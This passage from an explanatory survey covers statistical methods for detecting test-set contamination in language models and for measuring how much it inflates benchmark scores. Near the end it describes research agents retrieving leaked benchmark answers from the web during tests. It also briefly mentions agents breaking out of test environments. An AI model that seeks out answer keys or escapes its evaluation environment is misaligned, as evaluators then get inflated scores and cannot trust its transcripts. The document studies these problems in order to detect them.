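They also inserted 200 items from each of four benchmarks into a corpus of 27 million tokens, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on it for one pass, and tried to distinguish those items from 200 others per benchmark that they had held back. Min-K% reached an average AUROC of 86%, and the loss reached 84%. Detection is harder in real conditions, because 27 million tokens is a tiny fraction of a training run and the inserted items came at the end of the model's training. The result also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size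 of each training step. With a learning rate one-tenth as large, the AUROC on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, fell from 91% to 64%.

Min-K% still tends to flag unseen text made of common words, as *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out. A later version, Min-K%++, compares each token's logprob with those of all possible tokens at that position. This requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which closed services do not usually provide. *Gap-K%* (2026) uses the gap between the actual token and the model's top prediction. Its evaluation still relies partly on the Wikipedia pages that Shi and colleagues collected, and those pages have a serious flaw.

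### Why a single item is too noisy

The flaw is that the seen and unseen pages come from different years. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, replaced the seen pages with older Wikipedia text that the tested models, the Pythia family, had never trained on. The models had seen neither this text nor the recent pages, but Min-K% still separated the two with an AUROC of about 70%, so it was detecting the age of the text. When Maini and colleagues compared training text with held-back text from the same collection of Wikipedia pages, the AUROC was close to 50%. It ranged from 40% to 70% across different random samples of the training data.

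Some test items are more predictable than others, and these differences are much larger than the effect of seeing an item once among trillions of training tokens. Suppose the losses of unseen items follow a bell curve with a mean of 2.50 and a standard deviation of 0.50, and exposure lowers an item's loss by 0.05. A seen item then has a lower loss than an unseen one in only 53% of pairs, barely better than guessing. Exposure is even harder to detect in short items, because their loss is averaged over few tokens, so a single unusual name can change it more than exposure does.

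Averaging over many items makes the same small effect detectable. With 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen items, the standard error of the difference between the two average losses is 0.022, so a difference of 0.05 gives a p-value of about 0.01. Most newer methods therefore test a whole benchmark at once.

### The published order of the items

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, describe a way to test a whole benchmark without unseen items for comparison. Benchmarks are usually published as files, and a model trained on such a file may have learned the order of its items. ERNIE apparently had, since it recited items in the order of the test file. A model that has learned the order should give the items a higher total logprob in their published order than in a random one. If the model never trained on the file, the published order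 should have no such advantage.

The tester runs a permutation test, comparing the total logprob of the published order with the totals for m random shuffles. The p-value is

p = (number of shuffles with a higher logprob than the published order + 1)/(m + 1).

If the published order beats all 199 shuffles, p is (0 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 1/200.

With this formula, the p-value can never be lower than 1/(m + 1), and every shuffle requires running the whole benchmark through the model again. Oren and colleagues therefore prefer to split the benchmark into blocks of neighbouring items, using 50 blocks in most of their tests. Within each block, they shuffle the items repeatedly and subtract the average logprob of the shuffles from the logprob of the published order. If the model has not seen the file, the 50 differences should average about zero. A t-test compares that average with its standard error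 to give the p-value.

They checked the method by inserting ten test sets into about 20 billion tokens of training data and training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on it. The test gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ for all seven sets that appeared ten or more times. It missed the three that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. In another run, with one to seven copies of each set, the test began to detect sets at around four copies.

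The researchers found little evidence of contamination in public models. They tested LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and two older models on eight benchmarks, and most p-values were unremarkable. The lowest was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on the science questions of ARC-Easy, which they call borderline given how many tests they ran.

The guarantee against false alarms holds only if every order of the items was equally likely before publication, which isn't true if someone sorted the file by topic or difficulty. MMLU consists of 57 subject files, and on 14 of them the test raised an alarm for at least one of two models that were very unlikely to have trained on the benchmark. Some of those alarms may be due to chance, but Oren and colleagues suspect that the order of the items within the files caused them. They ask benchmark makers to shuffle their items before release and to state that they did.

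Reshuffling the items before training removes the signal. Training on paraphrases, as happened with Soofi S, also removes it unless the paraphrases keep the original order. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

### Dataset inference

Maini and colleagues pool many weak signals instead. Their method, dataset inference, needs a second set of items that resembles the suspect set but that the model cannot have seen. For example, a benchmark's makers might write 4,000 items, publish a random 2,000 and keep the rest private. The tester computes 52 scores for every item, including the loss, Min-K%, the change in loss after adding typos, and a comparison of the model's predictions with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

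No single score worked on every kind of text, so the tester combines 52 scores in a linear model. The tester fits it on half of the published and half of the private items to tell the two groups apart, then applies it to the remaining items and runs a t-test on the results. If the developer trained on neither group, the linear model should do no better than chance on these remaining items. A low p-value indicates that the AI model responds differently to the published items.

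The researchers tried this on the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a public text collection with a held-back portion. With 1,000 items in each group, the p-value was below 0.1 for all 20 parts of the Pile they tested. For more than half of the parts, about 100 items were enough. When they compared one unseen group with another, every p-value was above 0.1, although two false alarms in 20 would have been normal at that threshold.

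The result's reliability depends on how closely the two sets match. If the makers wrote the private items a year later or made them slightly harder, the linear model could learn that difference, and the test would falsely indicate exposure. The private items must also stay private, because a leak would make the two sets look alike and hide real exposure.

Few outsiders have such a set, and *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a variant that generates one. The tester cuts the suspect texts into snippets and trains a small language model, the generator, on some of them. The generator then writes a new ending for each of the other snippets, given its opening. The real endings form the suspect set, and the generated endings form the comparison set, which the tested model cannot have trained on.

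Generated text has distinctive patterns, so a classifier could separate the two sets even if the tested model had seen neither. The tester therefore trains two classifiers, one on the text alone and one on the text plus the tested model's scores, such as its loss. The p-value comes from testing whether the scores improve the separation. This works only if the generator is good enough that the text alone does not fully separate the sets, and training such a generator takes a lot of text.

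Other variants don't need logprobs. In *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), the tester fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect dataset and measures how much its output on the rest changes. The change is larger if the model had already been trained on the dataset, presumably because fine-tuning restores what later training had overwritten. This method requires a provider that lets customers fine-tune the model. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes another method that doesn't use logprobs, but it can fail if the developer trained on fewer than half of the samples.

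### Showing the model another item

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, need neither a comparison set nor a particular order of items. Their method, CoDeC, exploits the fact that models learn from examples in the prompt. If a benchmark is unfamiliar, reading one of its items first shows the model the format and style, and it usually predicts the next item better. If the model has trained on the benchmark, the example teaches it little and may disrupt a sequence it has memorized. For each item x, the tester computes

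Δ(x) = average logprob of x after another item − average logprob of x alone.

The CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ is negative. If the extra item lowers the average logprob of 85 items out of 100, the score is 85%, with a standard error of about 4 points.

Researchers at NVIDIA tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. It distinguished datasets in the training data from unseen ones with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% and 75.7% for the loss. But the unseen datasets all appeared after the models' training cutoffs, and many were a different kind of text from the training data. The comparison therefore has the same weakness as the Wikipedia pages, and 99.9% is probably too high.

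The CoDeC fine-tuning experiments are more convincing. In these experiments, fine-tuning a model on a dataset always raised its CoDeC score for that dataset above 90%. After fine-tuning on MMLU, however, the score was also high for MMLU questions that the model had not trained on. CoDeC thus measures familiarity with a kind of question, so a high score can result from training on the test itself, on similar practice questions, or on synthetic imitations.

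Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high CoDeC score does not prove that the test was in the training data. They treat a score as a warning if it is above 80% or far above other models' scores on the same benchmark. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, especially if their items have little in common, because the extra item then acts as noise. When they tested more than 40 recent models, most scores were well below the warning level.

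This breadth is useful against distributional contamination, which leaves no copied text to find, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know whether a developer trained on the test questions or only on the practice questions published with them. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, got correct results in only 201 of 335 independent trials of CoDeC and the two main forms of dataset inference.

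### Confidence in original and reworded questions

If a benchmark's answers are single letters and a developer trains a model to produce them without training it to predict the questions, loss and Min-K% have almost nothing to measure. *PaCoST* (Zhang, Lin and Wan, 2024) instead compares the model's confidence in its answer to each question with its confidence in its answer to a reworded copy.

An older chat model, Llama-2-Chat-7B, rewords the questions. The tested model answers both versions, and after each answer the tester asks it whether the answer is correct. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "Yes". If the model has trained on the original questions, its confidence should be higher for them than for the reworded ones. A paired t-test on the n differences uses

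t = mean difference/(standard deviation of the differences/√n).

With 400 questions, a mean difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.20, t is 2.0 and the p-value is about 0.02.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the answers to 1,000 questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge that was too new for the models to have seen. PaCoST gave p-values of 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for those questions, and 0.92 and 0.75 for questions left out of the fine-tuning. Both p-values for the fine-tuning questions were still below 0.05 with a sample of only 100. PaCoST did not flag either model before fine-tuning.

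They then ran the test on ten open models and six popular benchmarks, withholding the models' names. Of the 60 p-values, 24 were below 0.05, compared with about three expected by chance. Seven remained significant after a strict correction that divides the threshold by 60. They concluded that almost all the models and benchmarks were suspect.

Chance cannot explain that many low p-values, but exposure is not the only other explanation. If the rewordings are slightly clumsier than the originals, any model may be less confident in its answers to them. People checked the quality of the rewordings, and the method raised no alarms for the original models on WMDP, which is reassuring. But WMDP is only one benchmark, and rewording may reduce confidence more on others. In HellaSwag, for example, the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, so a small change in wording could matter more.

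### Flagging single items with a limit on errors

A tester who wants to remove the exposed items and rescore the model still needs a verdict on each item. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that limits the expected share of wrong verdicts among the flagged items. It requires a suspicion score, such as Min-K%, and a set of n items that the model is known not to have seen. Each suspect item gets what statisticians call a conformal p-value:

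p = (number of unseen items that look at least as suspicious + 1)/(n + 1).

If 4 of 999 unseen items have a score at least as suspicious as the suspect item's, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

Flagging every item with a p-value below 0.05 would wrongly flag about 50 items in a clean benchmark of 1,000. The standard remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the items from the lowest p-value to the highest. To limit the expected share of flagged items that are clean to 5%, the tester finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × r/1,000, and flags the first r items. At rank 40, for instance, the threshold is 0.002.

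The 5% limit applies to the expected share of flagged items that are flagged wrongly, so the actual share in any one benchmark may be higher. The guarantee requires that the known unseen items resemble the unseen items in the benchmark, so it shares the main difficulty of dataset inference. The guarantee also limits only false alarms, so if the underlying score is little better than guessing on single items, the procedure will flag very few and most of the exposed items will stay in the test.

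When a benchmark compares several models, an item that one of them has seen can distort the ranking of all of them. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to several models at once.

### Exposure during reinforcement learning

Loss and related measures work because pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning push a model to reproduce the training text. In the reinforcement learning used to improve reasoning, the model writes its own solutions, a program grades the final answers, and training makes successful solutions more likely. During this training, the model never has to predict the text of the question or of a published solution. Test items have been included at this stage, as the ZebraLogic puzzles were in Olmo 3's training.

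Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, built a detector around a side effect of this training: a model tends to settle on one way of solving the problems it practised. In their method, Self-Critique, the model first gives its most likely solution. The tester records the entropy at each token,

H = −Σ p log p,

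where the sum runs over the tokens that could come next. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one of two has a probability of 99%. The tester then shows the model its solution, asks for a different one and records the entropies again. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists of entropies, multiplied by the length of the shorter solution and divided by the length of the longer. For solutions of 200 and 250 tokens with a cosine similarity of 0.9, it is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A high score suggests that the model could not leave a path it had practised.

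The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on some items from four sets of mathematics and logic problems, and held back others. Self-Critique had an average AUROC of 70% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 64% on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. The best existing method reached 59% and 54% on the same two models, while Loss, Min-K% and Min-K%++ averaged between 42% and 53%, which is no better than guessing. Two of the sets come from AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 problems a year, so each AUROC for those sets is based on only 15 problems used in training and 15 held back, and has a standard error of around 9 points.

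Self-Critique needs only the probabilities of the few likeliest tokens at each step, which some services provide. Using the top three instead of the top 50 lowered the AUROC on AIME 2025 only from 71.6% to 70.2%. But Tao and colleagues note that models can also settle on a narrow reasoning path for problems they did not practise, and a problem with only one sensible solution would probably score high even if the model had not practised it. An AUROC of 70% is also too low to establish whether a model practised a particular problem.

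A tester's choice among these methods depends largely on the available access and on which assumption is safest:

| Method | What the tester needs | Main assumption | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, Min-K% | Logprobs of the item's tokens | Seen and unseen items are otherwise equally predictable | A score per item |
| Order test | Logprobs of the joined items | Every order was equally likely before publication | A p-value for the benchmark |
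| Dataset inference | Logprobs and a private, unseen set | The two sets differ only in exposure | A p-value for the dataset |
| Variant with generated comparison set | Logprobs and enough text to train a generator | The text-only classifier accounts for the generator's habits | A p-value for the dataset |
| CoDeC | Logprobs of the item's tokens | An extra item helps less with familiar material | A percentage for the benchmark |
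| PaCoST | Answers and the probability of "Yes" | Rewording alone does not lower confidence | A p-value for the benchmark |
| Conformal p-values | A score per item and known unseen items | The known unseen items resemble those in the benchmark | A list of items with a limited share of errors |
| Self-Critique | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each step | Practised problems fix the model on one path | A score per item |

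## Comparing scores on old, altered and new questions

If a model gained points because it had seen a test, it should do worse on similar questions that it has not seen. The gap between the two scores estimates how many points exposure added. Measuring it requires only the model's answers, so outsiders can do it with a closed model. But a gap can also arise because the new questions are harder or cover different topics, or because the model is so sensitive to wording that any change affects its score.

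### How ConStat estimates inflation

*ConStat*, from ETH Zurich, uses other models to correct for a difference in difficulty. The tester picks a reference benchmark that resembles the old one and runs a set of reference models on both. *ConStat* used 20 models from established companies and institutes, plus an imaginary one that guesses at random.

Suppose five reference models get the following scores. All the numbers in this example are invented.

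| Rank | Reference benchmark | Old benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 84% |
| 2 | 70% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 66% |
| 4 | 50% | 57% |
| 5 | 40% | 46% |

The tester ranks the scores separately on each benchmark, so the two scores in a row may belong to different models. A smooth curve fitted to the rows converts any score on the reference benchmark into a predicted score on the old one. A suspect model that gets 65% on the reference benchmark falls halfway between ranks 2 and 3, so its predicted score is about 70.5%. If it actually gets 82% on the old benchmark, the estimated inflation is

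82 − 70.5 = 11.5 points.

Simply subtracting one score from the other would have given 17 points, but 5.5 of those arise because the old benchmark is easier.

To see whether chance could explain the 11.5-point excess, the tester redraws the items and the reference models at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the excess many times. The method assumes that the recalculated values vary around 11.5 in the same way that estimates from new samples would vary around the true value. If the true inflation were zero, the original estimate would be 11.5 points too high. The p-value is therefore the share of recalculated values that are at least 11.5 points above the original estimate, which means 23 or more. If 20 of 1,000 values are that high, the p-value is 0.02.

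When a model scores higher on a benchmark than its score on a reference benchmark would predict, the likely explanation depends on the reference. If the reference rewords the old questions, the excess suggests that the model memorized the wording. If it contains new questions of the same kind, the model may have learned the particular questions in the old test. If it is a different benchmark for the same skill, the model may handle one format better. For example, Microsoft's small model Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than predicted from its score on another mathematics test, MathQA. The researchers suspect that this is because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while their version of MathQA required it to choose an option immediately.

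The researchers checked the method on 61 models they had deliberately fine-tuned on benchmark items or rewordings of them. With new items as the reference, it detected 98% of these models. Its estimates of score inflation were also close to the true values, which the researchers measured by training on half of each benchmark and testing on the other half. The best rival method detected 71%, even though the researchers had tuned its threshold on clean items. All 61 models were contaminated, so these percentages don't show how often either method wrongly flags a clean model.

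Among public models of the time, Llama-3-70B scored 6.6 points above its prediction on the science test ARC, and Mistral-7B scored 8.3 points above its prediction on GSM8K. The three leading 7-billion-parameter models on a popular public leaderboard scored about 9 points above their predictions on GSM8K. The researchers suggest that selection may have caused this excess, because the leaderboard listed thousands of models and people often chose settings by their benchmark scores. They count this as contamination because they define the term as any inflated score that does not carry over to similar tests, whatever the cause. However, selection can inflate a score even when no test items are in the training data.

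Contaminated reference models make the predicted score too high, so the method underestimates inflation. It can also miss training that helps with every question of one type. In the experiment with MuSR's murder mysteries described earlier, training on duplicates of half the items raised scores just as much on the other half. New mysteries of the same kind would have shown the same gain, leaving no excess to detect. Comparing against a different benchmark might reveal the gain, but differences in format and topic are most likely to interfere with that comparison.

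### A newly written twin of GSM8K

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a test written by hand to match GSM8K. Annotators saw example problems from GSM8K and wrote new ones of similar difficulty. The researchers checked that the two sets had similar human solve rates and numbers of solution steps, among other measures.

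Their conference poster describes a further check in which annotators saw five questions, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, compared with 20% for guessing, a difference that could be due to chance.

Zhang, Da and colleagues found that many models scored lower on the twin than on GSM8K, by up to 8 percentage points, but the leading models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's items also tended to have larger drops. This link makes contamination a more convincing explanation than slightly harder questions, which would not alone cause larger drops in those models. The small drops in leading models are less informative, since a model that can solve nearly all school arithmetic will do well on both tests even if it has memorized one of them.

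*ConStat* notes that the GSM1k comparison lacks a statistical test and that small differences between GSM8k and GSM1k may explain part of the drops in scores. These results concern models from 2024. A new test set written to match an old one loses its value once its questions circulate online.

### Changed names, numbers and wording

Altering old items takes less work than writing new ones. GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, turned GSM8K questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers. A template for the invented baker question used earlier would let the tester change the baker to a florist and the 3 trays of 12 rolls to 4 boxes of 15 tulips. The scores of the leading models of the time varied noticeably from one set of substitutions to another.

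Such variation could mean that a model had memorized the original numbers, or that it is unreliable at arithmetic. Some substitutions, such as 17 trays of 48 rolls, make the arithmetic harder. Other changes can make a question ambiguous. If the tester adds that five of the rolls are burnt, a model that leaves them out of the final count may have interpreted the question reasonably. The standard error also needs the same correction for versions of one template as for questions about one passage.

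Rewording alone can change many answers. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares four models' answers to seven equivalent wordings of each question, with five samples per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% across different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording.

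At a disagreement rate of 17.2%, the standard error of the difference between two wordings' scores on that test's 102 questions is √(0.172/102), or about 4 points. A 7-point drop on a single reworded version could therefore be due to chance.

Sensitivity to wording makes scores noisier, but it doesn't explain why a model would do best on the original wording. A tester can check for this by comparing the original with many rewordings. If the original had no special advantage, the chance that a model would do better on it than on all of 19 equally clear rewordings would be one in 20. As with PaCoST, an advantage may come from better wording rather than exposure.

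In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote new questions and found that models answered them inconsistently. Their benchmark has 544 simple questions in groups of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models were right 96–98% of the time on single attempts, but their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated attempts and variants. Memorization of these questions is unlikely to explain the inconsistency, since the questions were new.

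A stricter scoring rule lowers scores even if every variant is equally easy. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Comparing an ordinary score on an old test with a consistency score on its variants would therefore show a large gap even for a model that had never seen the test. A fair comparison requires the same scoring rule and number of attempts for both sets of questions.

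### Questions dated after the training cutoff

LiveCodeBench collects programming problems with their publication dates, and LiveBench adds new questions over time. Testers can compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Lower scores on the later questions may mean that the earlier ones were in the model's training data, or that the later ones are harder.

*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) describes a way to separate these explanations. The researchers measured how often problems from two sites, Codeforces and Project Euler, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. Among problems released before the models' training cutoff of September 2021, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better on those that appeared more often. For later problems, the researchers found no significant association between a problem's presence on GitHub and the models' performance.

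If the association arose only because people copied easier problems more often, it should have continued after the cutoff. Its disappearance therefore suggests that copies in the training data had helped the models. However, one of the sets, Project Euler, had only 73 later problems, which weakens the evidence because a real association could go undetected in such a small sample.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, showed that the pattern also depends on how testers construct the questions. They used o4-mini to write 1,643 multi-step problems from mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025. Eight models with various cutoffs scored an average of 2.2 points higher on problems from later papers (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8). That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the models' results as independent although all eight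 models answered the same questions.

The researchers then removed words from the papers' abstracts and asked models to fill in the blanks. In an earlier collection of papers, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on papers from after their cutoffs than on papers from before. In a sample of 400 papers from the researchers' own collection, three newer models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on the later papers. With five blanks per paper, the standard error of these differences is at least 2 points, so the evidence from the newer models is weak.

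They also had o4-mini reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing the solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on the original problems published after their cutoffs, but showed no clear decline on the reworded ones. On questions about dated news events, rewording usually reduced the decline but did not always remove it. GPT-4o-mini's score still fell by 5 points on reworded questions about events after its cutoff, compared with 7.6 points on the originals.

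These results do not rule out contamination as a cause of the original declines. If a model had memorized the older problems word for word, rewording them would remove that advantage and lower its scores to the level of its scores on newer problems. If rewording instead raised the scores on newer problems by making them clearer, contamination would be a less likely cause of the original decline. Testers therefore need to look at both scores, not just the gap between them.

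A model's training data may be contaminated even if its scores don't decline. Zhang, Dev and colleagues took 40 papers known to be in the training data of the open model OLMo2-7B-Instruct. They ranked 10,000 documents using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected an answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the generated problems. So a model trained on a paper can show little sign of it when solving a new problem based on that paper.

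The researchers also don't know why scores on the generated problems rose after the cutoff. They suggest that later papers may have produced easier questions. If so, changes in question difficulty over time can shift scores by as much as many estimates of contamination's effect.

Benchmarks with dated questions also need a continual supply of new ones. The 400 LiveCodeBench problems in this experiment came out between May 2023 and March 2024, so they are too old to serve as unseen questions for current models. Only problems published after a model's training cutoff can do that, and there may be few of them. If there are 60 and the model solves half, the standard error of its score is 6.5 percentage points, so a tester would struggle to detect any but the largest effects.

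### Whether private tests stay useful longer

One might expect private benchmarks to remain useful for longer, because developers cannot easily train on their items. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined this in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML that studied 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models and those models perform near the highest level observed so far.

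Their saturation index is

S = exp(−(d/SE)²),

where d is the difference between the first and fifth scores and SE is the standard error of that difference. The index is close to 1 when the top scores are almost equal, and close to 0 when they differ by much more than the estimated noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation, an index of at least 0.7. Older benchmarks tended to have higher values, although the simple trend with age was not statistically significant, and larger benchmarks had lower ones.

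Akhtar and colleagues' formula for the standard error uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results. For an invented benchmark with 400 items, on which the top model scores 92% and the fifth scores 87%, their formula gives an index of 0.77, which counts as high saturation. The ordinary standard error would give an index of 0.005, which counts as very low. They report that the ranking of benchmarks changes little between the two calculations, but only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same category. The finding that nearly half are saturated therefore depends heavily on their definition.

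A study of 60 benchmarks found no significant difference in saturation between public and private ones, and concluded that hiding the test data does not appear to prevent saturation. But only four of the benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had saturated, this would have been weak evidence that privacy helps, because four benchmarks with the same 50% chance of saturation as the public ones would all avoid it about 6% of the time. The data are compatible with privacy having no effect or a substantial one.

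The comparison is also weak evidence about leakage, because a private test can saturate without leaking if models have learned to do the task. Contamination can even lower the saturation index if it lifts one model well above its competitors, widening the gap at the top. The study gives benchmark makers a reason not to rely on privacy alone to keep a test useful, but it does not show that private tests leak as much as public ones.

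### Publishing questions in a form that resists training

Private tests make it harder for outsiders to verify scores, and refreshed tests make it harder to compare models over time. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from.

Their proposal relies on the fact that ordinary training requires a text's tokens, while answering a question requires them only at the start. The model first converts the question into lists of numbers called keys and values, which it stores in a cache at each layer. It can then write an answer from this cache and one further list of numbers, without returning to the text. The benchmark's makers would run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and publish these numbers along with the plain-text answer.

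The published numbers would have to meet three conditions. Recovering the question from them should be difficult or too expensive to be worthwhile, the model should answer much as it would from the original text, and a tester should be able to translate the numbers for another model. Al-Lawati and colleagues hope translation will work because research suggests that different models represent information in increasingly similar ways. A small sample of plain-text questions would help testers fit the translation.

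Translation could work better for models that resemble the anchor, which would raise their scores for a reason unrelated to ability. A tester would then have to separate this effect from real differences between models, much as ConStat has to separate inflation from difficulty.

Keeping the questions secret looks even harder. A model that can answer a question from its cache can often repeat the question when asked, and a developer could train on the result. In a standard language model, the first layer's keys and values depend only on each token and its position, so anyone with the anchor model's weights could also calculate them for every token in its vocabulary and find those that match the cache. Unless the makers alter or withhold these keys and values, the proposed format does not appear to meet the first condition.

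### Answers found during the run

New, private or unlearnable questions do not stop a model from finding answers during the test, the acquired route described at the beginning. Angulo and colleagues point out that even a benchmark released after a model's cutoff is vulnerable once its answers are online.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this happens. Research agents search the web repeatedly, read pages and combine what they find into an answer. The researchers ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical and scientific questions and examined the full record of each search.

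The researchers looked for three kinds of evidence that answers had leaked. They matched the web addresses in search results against patterns for exam sites, data-hosting sites and the benchmarks' names. They compared the question with each page the agent opened, dividing the length of the longest shared run of text by the length of the question. Finally, they used another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to judge whether the page gave direct evidence for the answer. On one benchmark with human-labelled cases, this last step found 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms. On another, people confirmed 95% of the leaks it flagged.

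A suspicious web address did not reliably mean a higher score. The agent did better on questions where such an address came up than on the remaining questions in four of the six benchmarks, and worse in the other two. Finding a leaked answer usually helped, but finding the question without its answer did not do so consistently. On MedMCQA, a test taken from Indian medical entrance exams, the share of correct provisional answers rose from 19% to 79% in the turn after the agent found a leaked answer. This somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the researchers counted a turn without a provisional answer as wrong.

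The agent found answers for 507 of the 2,089 MedMCQA questions and got about 95% of those right. Leaving those questions out lowers its score from 87.3% to about 84.7%. This 2.6-point drop is a fair estimate of the inflation only if those questions were about as hard as the others.

Wang and colleagues report score inflation of up to 4% on a set of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. That figure appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on the 77 questions where no suspicious address came up. But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The rest of the difference may be due to chance or to differences in difficulty between the two groups of questions.

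A high rate of leakage can also have little effect on a score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so search could have added only 2 points. Valyu, another commercial agent, opened no such pages for MedQA but opened them for 78% of questions from PubMedQA. Those questions come from abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical papers that Valyu appears to search. The original version of PubMedQA includes reading the abstract as part of the task, so whether this counts as contamination depends on what the tester meant to measure.

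Reviewers can find such cases by reading transcripts of what the agent did during the test. They look for searches that include a benchmark's name, visits to pages with its questions, searches through a project's version history, and points where the reasoning jumps from an unfinished solution to an answer the agent has just read. If an agent has broken out of the test environment, its transcript may be unreliable. Commercial research agents usually return only a summary and a list of web addresses, so an outside reviewer can see that an agent opened a page containing the answer, but often can't tell whether it used that answer.

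## Experiments that put test questions into training on purpose

Measuring how many points exposure added to a model's score requires knowing what the same model would have scored without it. Nobody can observe that score for a finished model. The methods in the previous section estimate it from other questions or other models, so their accuracy depends on how well these substitutes match the originals.

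An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing which test questions go into the training data. Some researchers train two otherwise identical models, one with the test in its training data and one without. Others put a random part of the test into one model's training data and compare its scores on that part with its scores on the rest.

### LeakScale's two adapters

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, built tasks that a model can answer reliably only if it has seen a private fact. One task is to select all records whose value is at least a certain threshold, which the model must choose from 3, 5, 7 and 9. The task includes a meaningless key, and a private list gives the correct threshold for that key. A model that has not seen the list can only guess, with a 25% chance of being right. A program inserts the model's choice into prepared code, which passes all its hidden tests only if the choice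 is correct.

These 2,048 tasks are called families because each comes in three wordings. Half use the database language SQL and half use Python. For each language, Singh trained two adapters for Mistral 7B and two for Gemma 4 31B. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained while the model's own weights stay fixed. Adapter A was trained on the private facts for 512 of that language's families, and adapter B on the facts for the other 512. Each model answered each wording 16 times with adapter A, 16 times with B and 16 times with neither, giving 589,824 answers.

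The paired estimate for one model and one language is

effect = (1/1,024) × Σ (accuracy with the adapter that saw the fact − accuracy with the other adapter),

where the sum runs over the 1,024 families. If the adapter that saw a family's fact gets 7 of 16 answers right and the other gets 4, that family contributes 18.75 points. The difficulty of the task cancels out because both accuracies are for the same task. A general difference between the adapters also cancels out. If A were 2 points better at everything, it would add 2 points to the differences for the families it saw and take 2 points off the differences for the families B saw.

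| Model and language | Without the fact | With the fact | Effect | Effect, reworded task | Effect, renamed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

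All twelve 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, but they don't account for variation between training runs because Singh trained each adapter only once. The design leaves little doubt that exposure caused the gains.

The size of the gains is weak evidence of how much leaked questions would raise scores on a real benchmark. Each adapter was trained heavily on every fact, in two formats, 32 times each. The facts also can't be worked out from the task, so exposure was the only way to do better than chance. On a real benchmark, a capable model would have solved many of the leaked questions anyway, and exposure could add points only on the rest. Singh's tests also ran at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.8, with the adapters' changes to the model scaled down to between 28% and 44% of full strength, and other settings might have produced quite different gains.

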